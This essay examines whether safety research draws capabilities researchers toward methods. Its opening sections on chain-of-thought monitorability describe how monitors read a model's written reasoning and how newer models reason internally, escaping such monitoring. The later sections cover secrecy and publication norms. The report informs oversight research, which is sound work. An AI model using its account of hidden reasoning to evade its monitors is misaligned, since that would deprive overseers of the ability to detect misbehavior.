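Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An automated monitor can read this text and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asked developers to keep this monitoring possible.

The argument starts from how Transformers work. Within one step, information passes through a fixed number of layers, so a long calculation has to use the written text as working memory. On hard enough problems, some of the model's real reasoning must therefore appear in the text, and people can usually understand it because the model learned to write from human language. Developers might lose this advantage if they change how they train models or adopt designs that let models do more of their reasoning internally.

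The paper had 41 authors, 22 of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Others came from Meta, Amazon, safety groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among four outside endorsers. The authors wrote as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

The paper made three requests of frontier developers:

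1. Develop good tests of monitorability, meaning how well monitors can detect a model's misbehavior from its written reasoning.
2. Publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.
3. Consider the results when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

The third request left developers a great deal of freedom. If a model's reasoning became harder to monitor, they might go back to an earlier version or accept some loss of monitorability in exchange for better alignment. The paper warned that a firm commitment to readable reasoning could rule out more effective safety methods.

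### What developers did

Developers made substantial progress on the first two requests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offered inexpensive measures within three months, using a prompt that any capable language model could run. OpenAI introduced its own tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* in December 2025 and released most of the data four months later, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They called monitorability "an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy".

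Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They looked for five kinds of information. All three companies fully reported how much a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning as well as watching its actions. They gave only partial information on the other four:

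- outside access to the raw reasoning and details of the model's design
- how readable the reasoning is
- whether it reflects what the model actually computed
- how much harmful behavior the monitor misses

The companies also used different definitions and tests, which makes their models hard to compare.

It is unclear how much of this was a response to the appeal. OpenAI might well have developed its tests anyway, since it had published research on monitoring written reasoning in March 2025, four months before the appeal. Bowen Baker and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both helped write the appeal and worked on the tests. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points to another incentive, which is that the EU's code of practice turns reporting on monitorability into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

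Progress on the third request is much harder to see. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in its system card. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

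OpenAI measured the decline and published it, as called for in the appeal. It may also have considered the results carefully before releasing the model, and nothing in the appeal required it to withhold it. But the appeal was mainly meant to preserve readable reasoning, and here it had not succeeded. Pachocki warned against a race toward models that cannot be monitored, and in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published days after the release, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

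By December, outside testing also made the trend clear. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, and the accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports one of the institute's measurements in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.

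### Why preserving it is expensive

Some of the decline seems to come from the same improvements that make models more capable. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without writing anything down when initial training makes them better at predicting text. Certain changes to a model's design have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, but acknowledged that the measures they used were imperfect proxies.

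If they are right, a developer can't fully preserve today's dependence on written reasoning without giving up some progress in its base models, a far greater sacrifice than running an extra test. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reaches much the same conclusion about pretraining and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

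Design changes may be easier to avoid, but developers could still give up a lot by forgoing them. According to news reports, GPT-6 Astra used a "looped" design, which lets a model do more reasoning internally, though OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. Davies and Bearman describe a coordination problem in which most developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without knowing that its competitors will do the same. OpenAI released Astra despite considerable criticism, and Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that concern for reputation may not be enough to make developers preserve monitorability.

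### Do cost and publishability explain the difference?

One hypothesis that fits both cases is that people follow a safety organization's advice when it is easy to try and leads to publishable work, but less so when it would make their models worse.

| Recommendation | Cheap to follow? | Publishable? | Did people follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study sparse autoencoders | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly safety researchers and academics |
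| Give them lower priority | Yes, except for people already invested in them | Negative results are, but stopping isn't | Some did, but research continued |
| Test and report on readable reasoning | Fairly | Yes | Mostly, with gaps |
| Preserve readable reasoning | Potentially very expensive | Partly | Not enough to prevent a decline |

The most useful comparison is between the two halves of the appeal. The same people made all the requests in the same paper, so the signers' prestige can't explain why developers reported on monitorability more readily than they preserved it. But outsiders can read system cards and can't observe training decisions, so developers may have given the third request more weight than is visible. Developers also had only a little over a year, and they needed tests before they could act on the results.

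Comparing the appeal with sparse autoencoders is less informative, because Anthropic's example reached researchers who were free to choose their own projects, while the appeal called for restraint from competing companies. The difference in response could come from the audience or the type of request as much as from the sacrifice required. The most widely followed recommendations also required little sacrifice and led to publishable work, so these cases can't show which matters more. Advice that requires little sacrifice but leads to no papers would help separate the two. Giving outside experts access to raw reasoning comes close, and all three companies did so only partially, but it also carries commercial risks because competitors could train their own models on the text.

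Neither case directly tests whether capabilities researchers follow a safety organization to a method that improves performance. Sparse autoencoders did little for capabilities, and preserving readable reasoning may limit them. If the hypothesis is right, a safety organization could more easily draw capabilities researchers toward a technique that improves performance than persuade them to give one up. But they might have adopted the technique without the organization's influence.

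Future work could test more directly whether developers pass over safety methods because they hurt performance. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that developers can improve monitorability by explicitly training for it, even in models where it has declined. Researchers don't yet know how well these gains survive further training. If the method works in frontier models without hurting their performance, this explanation predicts that developers will adopt it. If they still don't, something else must be holding them back.

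## How large could the effect be, given what would have happened anyway?

Nobody has measured how often a safety organization's interest in a known method leads capabilities researchers to adopt it. But we can roughly calculate how large the effect would be under different assumptions about the chance that this interest caused earlier adoption, the gain from the method, and how much sooner researchers adopted it.

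### From a better method to days of progress

How much a method's gain matters depends on the pace of ordinary progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. They used three families of Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with training compute, and attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year.

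If efficiency grows by a factor of G each year, it grows by G^t in t years. A method that multiplies efficiency by g is therefore worth

lead = 365 × ln g ÷ ln G days

Suppose a method gives a 1.2-fold gain, so a developer can train an equally capable model with a sixth less compute. With G = 6, the lead is 365 × 0.182 ÷ 1.792, or about 37 days of progress. If there is a 10% chance that the signal caused early adoption, the expected lead is about 4 days.

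This lead is temporary. Suppose the signal moved adoption forward by six months. AI would then reach any milestone that falls within those six months about 37 days early, but later milestones would arrive on the original schedule because others would have adopted the method by then anyway. A milestone that is equally likely to come at any time in the next five years has a one in ten chance of falling within the six months. On average, the signal brings it forward by about nine hours.

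The sixfold growth rate comes from data, but the 10%, the 1.2-fold gain and the six months are assumptions. The table shows how the result changes when each input varies on its own.

| Input changed | New value | Expected lead while it lasts | Average over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.7 days | 9 hours |
| Chance that the signal caused early adoption | 1% | 0.4 days | 1 hour |
| | 50% | 19 days | 45 hours |
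| Gain from the method | 1.02-fold | 0.4 days | 1 hour |
| | 2-fold | 14 days | 34 hours |
| Time by which adoption moved forward | 2 months | 3.7 days | 3 hours |
| | 3 years | 3.7 days | 53 hours |
| Yearly growth in efficiency | 3-fold | 6.1 days | 15 hours |
| | 50-fold | 1.7 days | 4 hours |

The chance that the signal caused early adoption matters most over these ranges, and it is also the input we know least about. The growth rate matters least, even though estimates of it vary enormously. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses threefold. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. At that rate the 1.2-fold method would have been worth about 128 days. (If algorithms hardly improved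 at all, any gain would be worth years, and the formula would stop being useful.)

The average ranges from about two minutes, with the first three inputs all at their low values, to six weeks, with all three at their high values. Six weeks is hard to believe because the inputs depend on one another. A method that doubles efficiency is unlikely to go unused for three years, since every developer has a strong reason to look for it.

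The starting assumptions are already generous for a typical method. Under them, a hundred such signals in a year would bring ten methods forward, and ten 1.2-fold gains multiply to 6.2, about as much as the whole field's algorithmic progress in a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also suggests the assumptions are generous. Patel and Han trained small models using public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. All the changes to models over those six years made training 3.7 times as efficient, while better data made it 12 times as efficient. The model changes averaged about 1.24-fold a year, so a single 1.2-fold method would nearly match a typical year of published model improvements. But Patel and Han think such improvements were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, which their small experiments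 couldn't capture.

### How much of progress comes from algorithms?

Algorithmic progress alone would take 37 days to match the method's gain, but developers also use more compute each year. Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models gain 0.55 points a year on their scale. Better algorithms would supply about 0.3 of those points without extra compute. The method's 1.2-fold gain equals about 0.03 points, which is a lead of about 20 days at the full rate of 0.55 points a year.

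Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms more weight. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If Kaplan is right, the true figure is closer to 37 days than to 20.

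When algorithms improve quickly, a developer with little compute can gain a lot from good methods. But any one method is a smaller part of the total, and a developer that misses it can catch up sooner by other means, so each leaked or borrowed method is not necessarily more dangerous. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research in 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. If algorithmic efficiency also improved at twice the old pace, the 37 days would become 19.

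Compute savings are also an awkward measure of the effect of RLHF and other methods that developers apply after a model's initial training. In Kaplan's data, cited in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The finished model's abilities are therefore a better measure of a post-training method's effect.

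### The case for a small effect

Safety researchers publish a small share of the ideas that capabilities researchers could try. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Pan counted 1,598 general-purpose reinforcement-learning methods in a year and a half. The 80 papers exclude unpublished work and papers from nonprofits, but including them would not close the gap.

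Those 80 papers have more influence than their number suggests, though, because 31 were about improving human feedback, where safety and capabilities overlap most. Delaney and colleagues also point out that companies have a commercial incentive to do safety research that makes their products more useful. The few methods safety teams take up are therefore more likely than average to interest capabilities researchers.

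Paul Christiano roughly estimates that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and paid no attention to capabilities externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that even 10% more *capabilities* researchers would add only about 3%, since they would crowd one another and still need compute, and safety researchers aren't trying to speed things up. One percent of a year is less than four days. That estimate covers everything safety researchers do, including inventing new methods, so the part due to their visible research choices must be smaller.

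Capabilities researchers also search hard for gains themselves. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 points of one another, or roughly four months of progress. When one company misses a method, its rivals evidently find it, or an equally good one, fairly soon.

### How often do others make the same discovery?

The history of science can help estimate whether others would have made a discovery anyway. In 1922 Ogburn and Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries that people had made independently. Matt Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists suggest an idea close to existing knowledge will occur to several people at once. Robert Merton went further and proposed that, in principle, all discoveries are made independently by more than one person, so the ones made only once need explaining.

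In the simplest model, the number of independent discoveries of an idea follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If one group finds an idea, the chance that at least one other group would also have found it is 1 − e^−μ, which is 63% when μ is 1 and 86% when μ is 2.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's thesis on more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as multiple discoveries if the papers independently displaced the same earlier reference, so that later authors cited them instead. Breakthroughs tended to be multiple discoveries, which supports Merton. But the number of discoveries per idea had a long tail, with a few ideas discovered many times, which didn't fit the Poisson model.

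The average is misleading if a few ideas attract most of the independent discoveries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of ideas attract 8.2 independent discoveries on average and the other 90% attract only 0.2. The overall average is still one per idea, but the typical idea has only an 18% chance of being found by someone else. Across all ideas, the chance is 26%, compared with 63% in the simple model. We therefore can't assume that others would soon have used a particular neglected method just because multiple discoveries are common.

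Counts of simultaneous discoveries may also be too high. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a search that flagged 18,417 papers as possible cases. The researchers checked 80 of the most cited and confirmed 64, but in 30 of these the same authors had reported their findings in several papers, and only 34 involved independent groups. People can also disagree about what counts as the same discovery. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) includes the objection that one famous example, the conservation of energy, wasn't really a simultaneous discovery.

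We can learn little from this research about timing, which is what a safety organization needs to know. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings were still unknown when he died, and others later rediscovered them, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. Science didn't depend on Cavendish for these findings, but if a rediscovery took decades, a signal could still have made it happen much sooner.

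A known method is easier to adopt independently because any researcher with the right problem can look it up instead of having to discover it. But if hundreds of people have already read about the method and passed it over, it may be a long time before a reader adopts it.

### The case for a large effect

Some methods take years to become widely used. Researchers had used sparse autoencoders on images about a decade before they became popular for studying language models, and had trained systems on human preferences five years before OpenAI and DeepMind made the approach work with deep networks. In both cases, progress elsewhere had made the old idea more useful, so neglect doesn't explain the whole delay. But even one year of neglect would be twice the six months in the example.

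A signal could also start a race, which the formula leaves out. If companies respond to one another by spending more, they speed up everything they work on, and that speedup lasts even after others adopt the method. A race that made AI progress 1% faster for a single year would bring later milestones forward by nearly four days. This equals the expected lead in the example, but it would last. ChatGPT had an effect of this kind, though estimates of the effect's size differ several-fold and RLHF was only part of the cause.

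Early gains may also compound, because better AI now helps build the next generation. Suppose AI doubles research speed each year. A developer whose models are 37 days ahead then works about 7% faster, and after six months it has gained about 13 extra days of progress at the original pace. It keeps this lead even after everyone else has the method. With a 10% chance that the signal was responsible, the lasting expected gain is a little over a day, several times the nine-hour average without compounding.

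METR found roughly the same doubling, but how much of it is due to AI is disputed. METR tentatively estimated 80%. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. If so, compounding would be correspondingly weaker.

Timing matters more if progress is about to accelerate. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. A six-month head start would then cover half of the one-year period that matters, instead of a tenth of a five-year period, and the average effect in the example would rise from nine hours to nearly two days.

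Companies seem to believe that information about their research is valuable to rivals. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said this was to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. This supports the idea that outsiders can learn something useful from what a leading company does. But the redacted details were confidential, whereas a visible choice to study a known method reveals only that someone is interested in it.

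### Cheap tests cut both ways

AI agents can now write the code for an experiment, run it and report the result, so following up a hint takes much less of a researcher's time. This could make weak signals more influential. In the earlier illustration, a safety organization's interest raised a team's estimate of the chance that a method would be useful from 2% to 2.5%, but the team only tested methods above 5%. If the time saved lowered that threshold to 2.25%, the same signal would lead the team to test the method.

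But if tests require even fewer resources and the threshold drops below 2%, the team will test the method whether or not anyone has shown interest in it. The signal can then change only the order of the tests, which matters less when tests are quick. In the earlier example, the shortlist that saved a laboratory 40 trials saved four years at ten trials a year, but would save only four days at ten trials a day.

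So as tests get easier to run, a signal's influence should first rise and then fall almost to nothing. How far this has gone probably depends on the method. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data are the kind automated researchers could simply test. For changes like these, signals are close to having no influence.

Other experiments remain expensive because agents supply labor but not chips. In a model of Greenblatt's that Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so ten times as much labor with the same compute gives only about 3.5 times as much progress. Small tests can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In one invented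 example, a method gives a 1.1-fold gain at a small scale and a fourfold gain with 100,000 times as much compute. By the formula above, those gains correspond to 19 days and nine months.

Visible research choices should therefore keep their influence longest for methods whose benefits appear only at large scale. A nonprofit's interest in such a method is weak evidence that it works, because the nonprofit usually can't afford a large enough test to settle the question either. A safety team inside a frontier company may have seen the results of such a test, so rivals have more reason to watch its choices.

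### Effects in the other direction

Research signals sometimes slow capabilities progress, most obviously by leading researchers to a dead end. Suppose that testing a method takes 1% of a developer's research effort for a year, and that progress is proportional to effort. The test then sets progress back by about 3.7 days, whatever the result. If a working method would save 37 days, testing it speeds up progress on average only when it has at least a 10% chance of working. A developer that tests less promising methods because a respected organization likes them therefore loses time on average. DeepSeek's trouble with step rewards may be an example.

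Competent teams will usually recognize an unpromising research direction, and small tests reduce the effort they waste on those they miss. Wasted effort is therefore unlikely to cancel the whole effect, but an estimate that counts only the successes will be too high.

A safety organization's visible work also attracts people. Christiano guesses that 10% more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by 3%. At that rate, drawing 1% of capabilities researchers into safety would slow progress by about 0.3%, or one day for each year they stayed. Sparse autoencoders probably had some effect like this, since they gave many academics an interesting research subject with little use for capabilities, but it is unknown how many of those academics would otherwise have worked on capabilities. Some people also enter AI through safety and later join a product team. Nobody seems to have counted the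 moves in either direction well enough to tell whether the net effect is to slow capabilities progress or speed it up.

### Should safety researchers avoid work that helps capabilities?

After ChatGPT's release, Christiano and Dan Hendrycks argued over how much weight safety researchers should give to such effects. Christiano thought researchers shouldn't avoid all safety work that also advances capabilities, because that would mean abandoning realistic approaches to safety, such as RLHF and work on robustness (making systems reliable in unusual conditions), for small delays.

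Hendrycks replied that plenty of safety research has no such side effects. He listed most work on adversarial robustness, transparency, honesty, anomaly detection, and trojans (hidden behaviors planted in a model). He agreed that the goal was to get as much safety as possible relative to capabilities, but he thought researchers would apply that standard badly because they are uncertain about the effects of their work, face commercial pressure, and are good at persuading themselves. He expected a rule of minimizing side effects to work more reliably, especially with large numbers of researchers. He believed that InstructGPT, which an alignment team developed, had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have.

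Christiano doubted that Hendrycks's examples were as clean as they looked. Unreliability and confident falsehoods keep companies from selling AI, so fixing them makes AI more valuable. Hendrycks answered that commercial value is different from general capabilities, meaning broadly useful abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction, and that a model can become more honest without getting better at these. They were partly arguing about different quantities, but both affect the speed of AI development, since revenue pays for more compute.

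They also disagreed about how to trade one goal against the other. Christiano proposed judging a project by

safety progress − X × acceleration

where X is how much safety progress one unit of acceleration cancels out. He compared a project that yields one unit of safety and no capabilities with an equally demanding one that yields ten units of safety and one of capabilities. The second is better if 10 − X is greater than 1, that is, if X is less than 9. A rule of minimizing externalities would choose the first project whatever the value of X. Christiano complained that he hadn't seen reasonable-looking estimates to justify so much emphasis on capabilities externalities.

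The calculations above favor Christiano when a safety organization only adopts a known method. An expected acceleration of hours or a few days would rarely justify giving up a promising safety project. Hendrycks is more convincing about who should make the estimates. A team whose company will profit from its method is badly placed to judge X or the acceleration, and some people who worked on RLHF had played down its commercial importance before ChatGPT. His confidence about transparency looks less justified now, because induction heads influenced the design of H3 and Mamba.

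Hendrycks and Christiano were closer on attention than the rest of their exchange suggests. Hendrycks acknowledged that any discussion of catastrophic risk might draw interest and investment to AI, but thought that anyone who worried about every such effect would have to stop discussing the risks altogether. Christiano wanted critics to object to companies deliberately generating hype, but not to safety research that makes their products work better.

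## Can an organization avoid the effect by keeping quiet?

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, announced that it would keep most of its results private. It would release a result only if it explicitly decided to, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

At the time, MIRI was looking for clearer ways to think about advanced AI, such as what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal. MIRI (2018) gave several reasons for doing this in private. It thought time was short and wanted to spend it on research rather than on explaining half-formed ideas to people who would get little from them. It compared its work to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electromagnetism, which other scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. It also thought its researchers would concentrate better if they didn't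 worry about how their work looked to outsiders.

Another reason for the new policy was that some researchers had been avoiding ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether they could help capabilities. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the policy, they could have an idea, share it with colleagues, and consider its dangers only if they wanted to publish it.

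MIRI explained the danger by analogy to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic computes an upper and a lower bound for each answer. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventors had no reason to hide it. Probability theory can't classify pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which its own insights would resemble, and thought this might justify very long delays in publishing them.

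None of these reasons concerns attention to known methods. MIRI worried about what other people might build from its new ideas, and it didn't think its interest in a subject drew many others to it. It wrote that most people in the field "look at us kind of funny" when its staff got excited about their theories. The announcement was also a recruiting pitch, so it even publicized some of MIRI's technical choices. MIRI said that it wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, often thought about that code in terms of type theory, and was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks.

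MIRI expected its secrecy policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. It also expected outside researchers to lose the benefit of its insights, and the policy to create social and administrative problems. MIRI had plans to reduce only the recruiting problem.

By December 2020, MIRI's leaders had concluded that the research push they began in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023 the institute made policy and public communication its main priorities, though it kept some research going and planned to communicate the results better. The failure is weak evidence against secrecy, since such speculative research often fails when done openly too. Outsiders also can't tell whether the policy kept anything useful from capabilities researchers, because they can't examine what MIRI never released. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio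 silent*, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the policy would at least generate data about its consequences, but it has generated very little.

### When silence is a clue

MIRI's announcement that it would keep quiet about its research drew press coverage, and Axios called the decision the most extreme reaction yet to worries about openness in AI research. Because the announcement itself attracted attention, an organization that wants less of it should probably not publicize such a decision.

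Bostrom argues that clumsy suppression can backfire because an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and invest more in it. His example of the allure of secrets is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. But people may have bought it out of curiosity, and a capabilities team needs a better reason than that to spend its computing budget on a method.

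Nuclear physics provides a closer parallel. In the spring of 1939, a group of physicists enlisted Niels Bohr's help to try to stop further publication on nuclear fission, as Smyth recounts in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the bomb project. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot, the foremost nuclear physicist in France, refused, apparently because an American journal had printed a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Publication continued for about another year. In April 1940, Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed, mainly because of fission.

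The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had discovered spontaneous fission with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940, so he had a personal reason to look for American work on the subject. According to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, he found that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and rightly concluded that there was a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research.

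His inference probably didn't make much difference. Flyorov already wanted the Soviet Union to resume the research, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained a secret British report that said an atom bomb was feasible. Stalin approved a program later that year, but he didn't make it a crash program until after Hiroshima.

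Silence can also have innocent explanations. The science bookseller Ptak writes that the lack of American response to the discovery of spontaneous fission helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. But he points out that Stalin had signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939, which gave Americans another reason not to reply. Flyorov read the silence correctly because he was an expert and a whole field had gone quiet at once. A single AI safety team that stops publishing on one technique leaves a much smaller gap, and may just have lost interest.

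### When outsiders learn nothing from silence

How much outsiders can infer from an organization's silence depends on how often it also keeps quiet about harmless work. In an earlier illustration, a capabilities team gave a known method a 2% chance of being useful and tested methods only if the chance exceeded 5%. Suppose a safety organization usually publishes, but goes silent on 30% of the methods that would help capabilities and 5% of those that wouldn't. Silence about a method then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.05 = 6, which raises the chance to about 11%, so the team tests the method.

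If the organization instead keeps quiet about 90% of its work, whether or not it would help capabilities, the ratio is 1 and the team learns nothing from the silence. But if only one method in 50 would help capabilities, the organization now withholds about 44 of the 49 harmless ones, up from two or three.

A compromise may be enough. If the organization keeps quiet about 90% of the useful methods and 60% of the harmless ones, the ratio is 1.5, the chance rises only to 3%, and the team still doesn't run the test. But the organization still withholds its work on about 29 harmless methods, and safety researchers could have used some of that work.

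Routine silence works best if it starts before there is anything to hide. If an organization has never published on a subject, no one will notice a gap in its publications. MIRI's policy was well designed in this respect because it withheld most results by default. Once news of the policy had faded, outsiders could learn little from the absence of any particular paper.

### What secrecy leaves visible

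An organization that publishes nothing still has to hire people, and a recruiting pitch can reveal a lot, as MIRI's mention of Haskell shows. Funders often announce their grants, and applicants who won't describe their methods may find it harder to get one.

Staff moves are also visible. In July 2026 the Financial Times described a change in Google DeepMind's research strategy, relying partly on the newspaper's own analysis of recent job moves. Most of the original authors on the papers about AlphaFold, the company's protein-structure system, had been reassigned within a year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. A rival could track a safety team's job moves in the same way. If the team hired three specialists in one old training method within a few months, its plans would be fairly obvious.

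Employees also leak information. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. These leaks were about the dangers of unreleased models, and few people would bother to leak the choice of a training method. But even companies with strong commercial reasons for secrecy can't keep their internal debates private.

Secrecy therefore hides an organization's results much better than its interests. This is a problem for an organization that worries only about revealing its interest in a method that is already public.

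### Should interpretability researchers publish?

Safety researchers have argued about secrecy most when discussing interpretability. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares, who led MIRI when it adopted its policy, supported the research but urged researchers to keep private any insight that could significantly advance capabilities. He thought the field was not yet close to such insights and that secrecy would hinder the growth it needed. But he expected the field to come across serious capabilities improvements before it succeeded enough to matter for safety, and thought it would have to go private before it found them.

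Soares also thought that people who want more secrecy should first apply it to research explicitly aimed at capabilities. For interpretability, he favored a network of researchers from different organizations who would share freely with one another and promise not to use their insights to advance capabilities.

One reply is that publication helps safety more than capabilities because so few people work on interpretability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that interpretability has 50 researchers and capabilities has 5,000. If a paper helps each field as much as five extra researchers would, it increases interpretability research by 10% and capabilities research by 0.1%. But this argument assumes the paper adds the same total amount to both fields. If it instead makes every researcher who reads it 1% more productive, and everyone in both fields reads it, both fields speed up by 1% regardless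 of size.

In a comment on Soares's post, 1a3orn objected that secrecy seems to have little downside only to people who expect a single great insight to solve interpretability. If progress depends on good software, that software needs thousands of users who report bugs and make small improvements, as happened with the open-source libraries for deep learning. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further along in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Six months is far more than the hours or days estimated earlier for one visible choice of a known method.

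Several researchers think that choosing what to study matters more than choosing what to publish. On this view, if a result would be harmful to publish, the researcher should usually have worked on something else. They also think newcomers worry far too much, since a first project is unlikely to produce an important capabilities advance by accident. Others point to Hyena, whose designers drew on interpretability research, as evidence that publication has already done harm.

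Caution can also stop useful research altogether. People tend to give more weight to a harm they might cause than to an equally uncertain benefit, so they may drop a good project over a small risk. MIRI described something like this among its own researchers and found that letting them work in private helped. Researchers without that privacy or trusted colleagues are more likely never to do the work. Another commenter on Soares's post feared that if only worried researchers go quiet, the fastest progress will come from teams that share freely and expect safety to need no special effort.

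Critics of secrecy have the better case for most current work, because shared tools have broad benefits and there are few examples of harm. Soares's argument is stronger for an exceptional result that would clearly make models more capable. But both sides are mainly arguing about new findings, and a researcher who is only deciding whether to reveal an interest in an old technique has much less to protect.

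### What company labs publish and withhold

Companies have become more secretive since MIRI's announcement, mostly for commercial reasons. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. It found some evidence of a broad decline in public research between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. The paper suggests that DeepMind may be withholding research to stay competitive, but also that the company has shifted from pure research toward building Gemini.

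*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) covered one startup executive's complaint that the rules would slow progress across the field, which would be a benefit to someone worried about capabilities.

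This kind of vetting also affects what outsiders can infer from published papers. If a company holds back its most commercially valuable work, it probably considers the methods it publishes less valuable. A safety paper from such a company could then be weaker evidence that a method is useful for capabilities than the company's reputation suggests. But companies may vet safety papers differently, and they don't always know which methods will prove valuable.

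Secrecy can also make companies less accountable. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* recounts that researchers told the Financial Times DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. DeepMind had also reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish.

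Delay can have the same effect. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety document and published a longer report only months later. Critics said this broke voluntary pledges Google made in 2023.

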